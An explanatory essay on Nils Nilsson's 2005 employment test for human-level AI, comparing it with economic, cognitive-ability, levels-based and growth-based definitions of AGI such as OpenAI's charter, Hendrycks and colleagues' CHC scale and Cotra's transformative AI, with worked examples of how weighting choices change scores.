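# Nilsson's employment test and economic-impact definitions of AGI

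## Nilsson's employment test

The employment test measures how close artificial intelligence has come to human ability by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nils Nilsson, an American computer scientist, proposed it in 2005 in the *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". The test is an early work-based definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Work-based definitions set the threshold for AGI by the work a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Other writers have since proposed impact-based definitions, which use a system's economic effects instead, such as faster growth or a large profit.

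Nilsson had worked in AI for nearly all of its history. According to the biography printed with his *Routes to the Summit*, a short text on the same goal, he co-invented the A* search algorithm and the STRIPS planning system, and directed the work on Shakey, an early mobile robot. In a 1980s paper on AI and employment, he had already argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people should welcome this because most of them would rather do something else.

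### From conversation to work

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to judge machines by their conversation. In the usual modern version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The test avoids having to define thinking, but it rewards imitation, and it gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers can make progress for decades without changing the result. Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), cites Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, who argued on practical and methodological grounds against using the test to measure progress at all. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to establish the term AGI, writes that Turing and Nilsson both looked at behaviour rather than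 inner workings, but that Nilsson cared whether a machine could do the useful things people do, not whether it could pass for a person.

Nilsson argues that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans can do, including their jobs. Programs pass his test when they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. He measures progress toward human-level AI by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", according to a passage from his article quoted by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit.

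Nilsson took the jobs for his test from the classifications of America's Job Bank, a vacancy service that the US Department of Labor ran at the time, and printed a sample of 22. The sample includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, hand packer, paralegal, computer programmer, financial examiner, geographer and marriage counsellor. Nilsson (2008) put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a Stanford lecture that presents the employment test alongside the Turing test. At least nine of the 22 jobs in the sample need a body and hands, so software without a robot could score at most 13 out of 22, or 59%, on it. Nilsson seems to have intended this, since he wrote in the 2010 book that he had in mind every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management.

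Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do every one of them. That is a good answer to a researcher who claims to be aiming at human-level AI but wants an easier test. But it doesn't account for the fact that no single human can do all the jobs that humans do as a population.

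*What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, leans toward Nilsson's test as its working definition. It concedes that the test is a bit unfair, because probably no individual could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations. But it argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep would train much faster. On this reading, the standard is the learning ability of one gifted human with a great deal of extra time. MIRI ranks the test as the hardest of four, above the Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and taking a university degree. The Foresight Institute similarly observes that anything that can do a housekeeping cleaner's job can already make the coffee.

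MIRI also suggests that someone could run the test by drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and scoring machines on the exams. The model is the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. This would be far cheaper than putting machines into 1,500 workplaces. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, gives a reason to distrust the scores: human exams are designed on the assumption that everyone who sits them shares the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner doesn't check whether a trainee paralegal can remember on Friday what a client asked for on Monday, because every trainee can, but would have to check this with a machine.

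Nilsson's first wording of the test requires programs to perform the jobs. Later in the article, as MIRI reports, he considers only whether "we have the capability to automate" a job, regardless of whether employers have done so. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Counting vanished jobs would be misleading in such a case, since buggy-whip makers lost their trade because of the motor car and no machine had to learn it. The 2010 book uses the second version, in which human-level AI requires, at a minimum, "knowing how to build" machines that could take over today's paid work.

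Nilsson's test, in its final form, is about whether a machine could do the work at an acceptable cost (feasibility), not whether anyone uses it for the work (adoption).

### One learner or a thousand specialists

A high score on the test does not require one general machine, since engineers could in principle reach 100% by writing a separate program for each job on the list. Nilsson argued against this approach in the same article. He wanted "educable" systems, general-purpose programs that could be taught any of the thousands of human jobs. They would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, which had to include the ability to improve through learning.

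Nilsson had described the idea ten years earlier, in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). AI, he wrote, had moved away from general problem-solvers toward "performance programs", each highly competent in one narrow area. He predicted a swing back to general programs, which he called "habile", that would use the narrow ones as tools, much as a person uses a calculator. A year later he set the challenge of building a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building with no special fittings for robots. The robot must do any task that the occupants could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and it must work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought teaching mattered because he doubted that the robot's builders could foresee every request and load a program for each. The robot would have to plan, and learn some tasks on the spot.

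Nilsson relied on earlier researchers for his ideas about how to reach human-level AI. Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had written in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of the methods it learned on the previous one. Nilsson thought Minsky was exactly right. By 2010 he judged that the alternatives, building in advanced resources from the start or simulating evolution, had produced useful tools but no human-level AI.

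The office robot's year on the job tests whether it can learn, though, while the employment test measures only the fraction of jobs that machines can do. That fraction is the same whether one system learned all the jobs or a thousand teams programmed them one by one. Critics who deny that doing jobs shows general intelligence can object to the test on this ground.

AGI researchers adopted Nilsson's goal within a few years. A group of them met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap for the field, and Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought that general intelligence in humans was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail, and that a "pragmatic, high-level goal" was the best the field could agree on. For that goal they quoted Nilsson's article, which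 said human-level AI implies that most paid tasks could be automated, and that the way to achieve it is through educable systems.

Adams and colleagues also shared Nilsson's dislike of specialised systems. Their example was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre support, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. The list of requirements they adapted for AGI therefore starts with the rule that new tasks must not need reprogramming. The roadmap does not use Nilsson's fraction of jobs, which would have given them little guidance because every machine of 2009 scored close to zero on it. They based their milestones on child development instead, arranging seven scenarios by the level of cognitive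 development each would need.

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes the same claim by Nilsson about paid tasks in an essay on what he calls the Turing Trap. He warns that if human-like AI replaces workers where it could have made them more productive, wealth and power may concentrate, and people who have lost their bargaining power will have no means of changing the outcome. For Brynjolfsson, a rising score on Nilsson's scale might be bad news, depending on how employers use the machines.

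### Five choices in any such definition

Two people could apply the measure "the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably" to the same machine and report very different numbers. Anyone who defines AGI by work has to decide what unit of work to count, how to weight those units, how well the machine must perform, how to account for cost, and whether to measure feasibility or adoption.

A task is one piece of work, such as proofreading a contract. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. Nilsson used "jobs" to mean the classifications on a government list, so in these terms he was counting occupations.

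In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Three years later an OECD study put the figure at 9%. Sendfull's *Principle #2*, a newsletter essay on automation, attributes the gap to Frey and Osborne treating each occupation as a single unit, while the OECD study broke jobs into tasks. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not. Their model then gave the other occupations a probability of automation based on how far each relied on nine skills that are hard to automate. A worker in an occupation with a high probability may still do some tasks that machines can't.

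Each occupation on a list can count equally or be weighted by the number of people who do the work or by what they earn. The choice of weights seems to matter little when task scores are combined into a score for an occupation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* rebuilt an index by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that rates how well machine learning suits each of 18,939 tasks and averages the ratings by occupation. Weighting the tasks by importance gave almost the same occupation scores as counting them equally, with a correlation of 0.986. The choice could matter more when combining occupations, because the number of workers and their salaries differ enormously between them.

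The weighting also excludes some work entirely. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Nilsson's test counts only conspicuous, paid jobs and leaves out unpaid and unnoticed digital labour. A parent's work at home also gets a weight of zero because it isn't a paid job.

Nilsson asked for acceptable work, which is roughly what an employer asks of an ordinary member of staff. Others require the machine to outperform human workers, or even the best of them. "Acceptable" has to be defined before anyone can score it, and *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) makes one of the more careful attempts. It counts a subtask as done if a supervisor, client or regulator would find the output satisfactory. A person may check the result quickly, as a manager would with any employee, but if they have to revise it substantially,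 the subtask does not count. The score for a whole task is the share of working time that the completed subtasks take up. The rules exclude physical subtasks, so a dishwasher's core work could never count, although Nilsson included dishwashers on his list.

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and considers the latter more relevant to economic questions such as job displacement. A robot that does a $30,000 job for $200,000 a year shows that a machine can do the job, but no employer will buy one. Nilsson doesn't mention price in his test, although in his 2010 book he names the wish to replace "more expensive humans" as one of two forces that will keep AI research going.

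**Feasibility or adoption.** Estimating which jobs machines could do requires tests or expert judgement, while counting the jobs employers have automated requires only looking at workplaces, though that count also reflects prices, laws and habits. The two measures can differ widely. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) measured adoption using 1,505 expert reports of how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two expert ratings of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15% of the variation in those reports, while 25 ordinary job features explained about 55%. Expert ratings of which jobs were vulnerable therefore gave little guidance to which jobs employers had automated.

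Four later definitions differ from Nilsson's on these points. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines transformative AI by its effect on world economic growth. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can make $1 million. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

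| Definition | Unit | Weights | Bar | Cost | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson: employment test | Occupation (he wrote "jobs") | None stated; on the plain reading each entry counts once | Acceptable work | Not stated | Feasibility |
| Grace: HLMI and FAOL | Task (HLMI), occupation (FAOL) | Not needed, since machines must manage all of them | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers | Feasibility |
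| Cotra: transformative AI | The whole economy | Value of output | Growth on the scale of an Industrial Revolution | No set limit, but AI too dear to use adds no growth | Adoption, real or assumed |
| Suleyman: money-making test | One business project | Money earned | A fixed sum | A fixed starting budget | A live trial with paying customers |
| OpenAI: charter | "Work", no unit given | Economic value | Better than humans at most of it | Not stated | Feasibility |

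Nilsson's test sets the lowest bar for each occupation of any definition in the table. A machine that matched a mediocre paralegal but cost twice as much would count toward his fraction of jobs, but would fail both of Grace's milestones. OpenAI's definition is the hardest to compare with the others, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most kinds of paid work, most hours of it or most of its value.

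### A worked example

A small invented economy shows how far the weights alone can move the result. It has 100 workers in four occupations.

| Occupation | Workers | Salary | Total wages | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | 29% |
| Paralegal | 10 | $60,000 | $0.6 million | 14% |
| Shop assistant | 50 | $30,000 | $1.5 million | 36% |
| Home health aide | 30 | $30,000 | $0.9 million | 21% |

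If an AI can do everything that programmers and paralegals do, but nothing that workers in the other two occupations do, its score is the weight of those first two occupations divided by the total weight of all four. The score is 50% (2 out of 4) if the occupations are weighted equally, 20% (20 out of 100) if they are weighted by number of workers, and 43% ($1.8 million out of $4.2 million) if they are weighted by wages.

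The weights can also reverse a ranking. A rival machine that could replace only the shop assistants would score 25% by occupations, 50% by workers and 36% by wages. The first AI is ahead on two of these scales and far behind on the third, so which machine is closer to human level depends on the choice of weights.

Another weakness of Nilsson's own scale, which weights each entry equally, is that the score depends on how finely the list divides occupations. If a statistician splits "shop assistant" into five entries for food, clothes, furniture, books and hardware, the economy then has eight occupations and the first AI's score drops from 50% to 25%, even though neither the AI nor the work has changed. The lists researchers use do vary this much. Frey and Osborne's had 702 occupations, Scholl and Hanson's had 832, and Nilsson's had more than 1,500.

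The score also depends on the remaining choices, which are whether to consider cost and whether to count jobs or tasks. If the AI costs $80,000 a year for each worker it replaces, and a job counts only when the AI is cheaper than the worker, paralegals drop out and the AI covers 25% of occupations, 10% of workers and 29% of wages. A different AI might be able to do tasks that take up four-fifths of the working time in each of the four occupations, but be unable to do any whole job alone. It would score 80% if tasks were counted and weighted by time, but zero if only whole jobs counted.

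If employers have so far given the first AI half of the programmers' jobs and no others, adoption is 5% of workers, while feasibility is 20%. Weighting by wages can lower an AI's score even when its abilities haven't changed. If competition from the AI cuts programmers' pay from $120,000 to $60,000 and all ten keep their jobs, total wages fall to $3.6 million, of which $1.2 million goes to occupations the AI can do. Its score by wages then falls from 43% to 33%.

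## Whether doing jobs shows general intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on how to weight the jobs, a high score might not mean that a machine was generally intelligent. The employment test assumes a link between jobs and intelligence, which can involve two separate claims. One is that any generally intelligent machine could do human jobs, so a machine that can't do them lacks general intelligence. The other is that only a generally intelligent machine could do those jobs, so a machine that does them has general intelligence. People can accept either claim without the other, and in the argument over AGI they often do.

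A clever person with no medical training can't do a surgeon's job, but that is no reason to doubt her general intelligence. Likewise, a machine's failure at a job is evidence that it lacks general intelligence only if it had the training, tools and permissions that a human in the same job would have had.

Doing any one job is weak evidence of general intelligence. "Computer" was once a job title, and the calculating machines that replaced those workers could do little besides arithmetic. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, about the pocket calculator, which lacks general intelligence however good it is at sums. Success at a thousand dissimilar jobs is much better evidence, because a machine is unlikely to have a separate trick for each one.

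Doing jobs still isn't proof of general intelligence, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every message anyone could type, could handle any task done through a keyboard, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. Maudlin thinks it doesn't matter that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. He concludes that we should judge a system by how it produces its answers as well as by the answers themselves.

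### Economic value is not a cognitive property

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, denies that economic value measures cognition, for two reasons. A firm may replace a worker because a machine is cheaper or can serve more customers at once, even if the machine understands far less than the worker. A machine may also match human thinking at something nobody pays for. On this view, defining AGI by its market effect mixes a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. Such a definition may suit a forecast of what will happen to workers, but anyone who uses it to measure intelligence has to argue that market effect and intelligence are connected.

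The objection that doing jobs doesn't show general intelligence is stronger against impact-based definitions than against Nilsson's. A supermarket that installs self-service tills needs fewer cashiers, but the customers now do the scanning, so the tills aren't doing a cashier's job. A measure of jobs lost or wages saved would count the tills anyway, though Nilsson would not. Profit is an even weaker measure of cognition, since a company can make money from a patent or a fashion. Nilsson's test still faces the calculator problem, which is that a machine may do acceptable work in one occupation by means that would be useless in any other.

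The best defence of economic definitions, as Aguilera Briones presents it, is that AGI matters because of the effect it would have on work, so a definition tied to work measures what society cares about. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) discusses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that AGI is an outdated scientific concept, like phlogiston, because scientists now break intelligence down into capabilities that can be present in different ways. The post is sympathetic to this argument and adds that intelligence also looks like a set of distinct capabilities from a computer science perspective. If there is no single cognitive property for a definition of AGI to capture, economic definitions can't be faulted for missing it.

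Aguilera Briones also built a scheme that rates five families of definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria. Together, the criteria indicate whether independent evaluators could use a definition to decide whether a given system was AGI.

| Family | Clear test | Breadth | Position on autonomy | Standard of comparison | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming humans on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
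| Economic | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human cognitive tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The scores for the economic family apply only to OpenAI's charter. The charter compares systems with human workers, but doesn't specify quality or cost. It is meant to cover many kinds of work, though whoever applies it must choose the occupations. It requires systems to be "highly autonomous" without giving a condition that anyone could check. A test would be possible in principle, but it would be enormous, and evaluators would struggle to determine what a system could do without deploying it.

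Aguilera Briones chose the criteria and did all the scoring, so the table records one person's judgement. A low score means that a definition is hard to apply, but the definition could still be right about intelligence. Nilsson's test isn't in the table, but it would probably score higher than the charter on breadth, because he used a list of jobs that existed before any machine took the test.

### Many narrow systems could pass together

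Nilsson wanted one educable system, but a large set of specialised programs could get the same score on his test without any of them being generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones says that economic definitions of AGI openly allow a "collection of systems".

A defender can reply that the human workforce is also made up of specialists, so it is fair to compare a whole economy with a set of machines. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find a version of this view in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compares machines with individuals and with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and he treats firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. He also denies that a machine needs general intelligence to match human performance.

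This argument supports the claim that a set of specialist programs could match the economy, but it gives no reason to call the set AGI. It also doesn't account for new occupations. People retrain for them, but a set of fixed programs can't do a new job until engineers write another program.

According to Aguilera Briones, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. An employment test could apply this idea by giving a system jobs its builders hadn't prepared it for, along with the training a new employee gets, and scoring it after the same number of weeks. A collection of fixed programs would fail. But this version of the test would take far longer to run, and the testers would need to know what the builders had trained the system on.

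### Some jobs need a body, a licence or a human being

A brilliant program could fail every physical job in Nilsson's sample because it lacked good mechanical hands. Chen and colleagues argue that such failures are not evidence against general intelligence. They point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

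Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, replies that people who think intelligence needs a body usually think so because an intelligent system has to get feedback from its environment and adapt to it, and rarely because they believe bodies are special in themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* counts both coordinating a body and understanding how objects and forces interact as types of physical intelligence. A roofer's helper who notices a rotten board and works around it is using both, so leaving out every physical job would also leave out some thinking.

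Licensing requirements are easier to deal with. A law that lets only registered doctors prescribe drugs would bar a machine from prescribing them even if it had the ability. Since Nilsson's final wording is about feasibility, a tester can ask whether the machine could do the work if the law allowed it.

Grace's surveys take the usual approach to work that needs a human being, such as serving on a jury, and exclude it. But exclusions can change the score a great deal. Dropping the nine physical jobs from Nilsson's sample would raise the highest possible score for software without a robot from 59% to 100%. People also won't always agree on which jobs need a human. Nilsson's sample includes marriage counsellor, and some couples would never accept a machine in that role, however good its advice.

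### Unpaid work counts for nothing

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that defining AGI by economically valuable work assumes other work is less valuable. They call this a normative assumption, meaning a judgement about what is worth having. They find it most explicit in OpenAI's charter, and see similar values in Suleyman's money-making test and Nilsson's employment test.

Their argument starts from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. So any definition of intelligence, in people or machines, includes a choice about which behaviour matters.

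Defenders of economic definitions can reply that if every definition contains a value judgement, containing one isn't a special fault of definitions by paid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept this, since they regard such judgements as legitimate matters of disagreement. But they object to presenting them as technical questions and leaving them to experts and companies.

Much unpaid work has a paid counterpart. A machine that could do the jobs of a nanny, a cook, a cleaner and a care assistant could do many of the tasks of a parent at home. Leaving out unpaid work therefore distorts the weight given to each kind of work more than the range of abilities the test covers. If work were weighted by hours, adding the unpaid hours reported in time-use surveys could correct much of this distortion.

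### The list of occupations changes

Suppose a list has 100 occupations and machines learn to do 40 of them. Employers stop hiring people for those 40, and 40 new occupations appear that machines can't yet do. The machines still score 40% on the old list but zero on the updated one. Aguilera Briones marks OpenAI's charter down for stability because it has no rule for reinterpreting the set of occupations as it changes.

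One remedy is to freeze the list. For example, Aguilera Briones mentions a common forecasting threshold, which is met when AI could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. But such a list goes out of date, and developers can build a system for each entry, which brings back the problem of narrow systems. An updated list would test whether machines can learn new occupations. If they kept scoring near zero on occupations that people learned within months, that would be good evidence that the machines weren't the educable systems Nilsson wanted.

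### Definition by cognitive ability

The main alternative to judging machines by their work is to test their mental abilities directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Using one adult as the standard avoids the problem that no individual can do every job.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by applying factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, to more than a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues give each broad ability a weight of 10% and define AGI as a score of 100%. They divide each ability into narrower ones. General knowledge, for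 example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. For each ability they specify tasks adapted from human tests, which anyone can give to an AI by hand.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
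| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Giving every ability the same weight is a choice, as it is with jobs when they are counted. A system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90%, though few employers would keep a worker who learned nothing from one week to the next.

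Hendrycks and colleagues don't use economic measures because they want to define human-level AI, not what they call economy-level AI. They test abilities that educated people commonly have and leave out the specialised know-how spread across a whole workforce. They also leave out physical skills, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it could do 57% of jobs.

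The weak point is applying human tests to machines. In rich countries, IQ tests often predict how well people do in their studies and careers, but IEEE Spectrum cautions that an AI's abilities "aren't bundled in the same way". A machine might pass the test for each ability but be unable to combine those abilities over a week of real work. Aguilera Briones also leaves open whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people.

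Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. That complaint about intelligence tests does not apply to jobs, which existed because people wanted the work done, not to measure intelligence.

### Levels of performance and autonomy

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's depth of performance separately from its breadth, so a program can be superhuman at one thing and still be narrow. Their five levels of performance are:

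- emerging, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- competent, at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert, at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- virtuoso, at least at the 99th percentile
- superhuman, better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" classed the leading language models of the time as "emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones notes that, according to the paper, most earlier uses of the term AGI matched the "competent" level, which no public system had reached.

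A separate scale for autonomy describes how people and the system share the work. The AI can be a tool, a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads while a person guides it, or an agent that works alone. This matters for employment because a model that drafts a contract whenever a lawyer asks may have the same legal ability as one that handles the whole case, but only the second could replace the lawyer.

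Morris and colleagues reject defining AGI by economic value alone. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Morris and colleagues want the tasks in any test to also reflect other things that people value, even if these are harder to automate or quantify. Morris and colleagues also leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that choice unexplained, since physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones.

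### Opposite verdicts on the same systems

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues concluded that current large language models are AGI. They started from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman ability, since people lack all three, and that it doesn't require a human-like design either.

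Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that this is already more than people ask of one another.

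They leave work out of the definition of general intelligence. According to Johnson, they see speed, efficiency and profitability as possible outputs of general intelligence, not defining qualities. They also concede that the models don't set their own goals, and that even coding agents usually start only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that a system like the Oracle of Delphi, which answers accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

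An oracle could not do most jobs, because they require noticing what needs doing. It would fail OpenAI's charter definition, which requires "highly autonomous" systems, and without a body it could score at most 59% on Nilsson's sample. So the same model can be AGI by Chen and colleagues' definition but fall well short by a job-based one, even if both sides agree on what it can do.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, use evidence about work to argue that Chen and colleagues are wrong. They cite 2023 studies as showing that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms had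 seen meaningful returns.

Yet Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise people who redefine AGI in economic terms. They can consistently hold both positions because they treat success at work as an expected result of general intelligence, not as its definition. Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning, because the 2023 studies are about older models than those Chen and colleagues were judging, and a firm's returns depend on how it uses AI as well as on what the AI can do. Chen and colleagues could accept all these figures without changing their verdict.

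Cognitive definitions don't all support Chen and colleagues either, since GPT-5 scored only 57% under the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Aguilera Briones applied all five families of definitions to a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be supported only under the family that counts outperforming humans on tasks. It couldn't be settled under the economic family, because nobody had shown that AI was replacing labour on a broad scale.

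Some critics object to the definition itself. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds it puzzling that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then say that requiring a body shows a bias toward humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and considers their question a bigger problem than their argument.

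### Dropping the comparison with humans

*The next Turing tests*, an August 2026 article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Collins and colleagues, proposes to stop using humans as the yardstick. Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls that he was already calling in 2000 for intelligence tests that were "non-anthropomorphic" and gave more than a pass or a fail.

*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University, describes a new proposal that replaces the question of whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a person with three standpoints. Diversity is about whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, without ranking every system on a single scale. Partnership is about whether people who work with the AI become more capable, or rely on it too much and lose their skills. Systemicity is about whether using the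 AI benefits society as a whole over the longer term.

These standpoints can rank machines very differently from the employment test. An AI that made nurses much better at their work, but couldn't do the whole job of any nurse, could do well on partnership while adding nothing to Nilsson's fraction. If an AI did nursing jobs acceptably while human nurses lost their skills, it would raise the fraction but do badly on partnership. But adopting the new approach means giving up the single number Nilsson wanted as a measure of how close machines have come to human ability.

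## Cotra's definition by economic growth

Cotra's definition also avoids comparing a machine with a human worker, but it still uses a single number, the growth rate of the world economy. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, defines transformative AI as software that would make the economy grow about ten times faster if people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it".

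The term "transformative AI" is older than Cotra's report. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in a 2016 blog post, when he ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave such AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which mattered for how much Open Philanthropy should spend on risks from AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky later described it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and focused on systems that could automate scientific and technological research.

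Karnofsky's comparison conveys scale, but people could easily disagree about whether a given change was as big as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, who worked for him, put a number on it. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would raise growth to 20–30% a year.

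### What 20–30% a year means

If an economy grows at a constant rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 101 |
| 1% | 70 | 110 |
| 3% | 23 | 134 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 619 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 931 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra expressed the threshold as a fall in the economy's doubling time from 25 years to two and a half. That is growth of 32% a year, slightly stricter than the report's threshold.

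Cotra's choice to measure acceleration as a ratio matters much more. The Industrial Revolution added about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and the same increase today would raise growth only from 3% to about 4%. Her bar is so high because she multiplies a rate that is already high by historical standards. If growth first slowed to 1%, a tenfold acceleration would require growth of only 10%.

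### A claim about potential

Because Cotra's definition assumes the software is used wherever that would be profitable, it concerns what the software could do for the economy. A company might release a system that would raise growth to 25% if every firm that could profit from it used it. If most firms take years to reorganise and measured growth stays at 4%, the system is still transformative by this definition. Low measured growth therefore doesn't refute a claim that transformative AI exists, but it is some evidence against the claim, and it becomes stronger evidence the longer firms have had to adopt the system.

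Shorter versions of the definition often leave out the condition. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes Cotra's transformative AI as AI that "drives" world output to grow at about 20–30% a year. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra described it as "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration. If adoption took ten years, these two wordings would give dates ten years apart for the same software.

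*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people forecast under the name of AGI: technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Cotra defines her threshold by transformation, but she assumes deployment, so the date the threshold is reached depends on capability.

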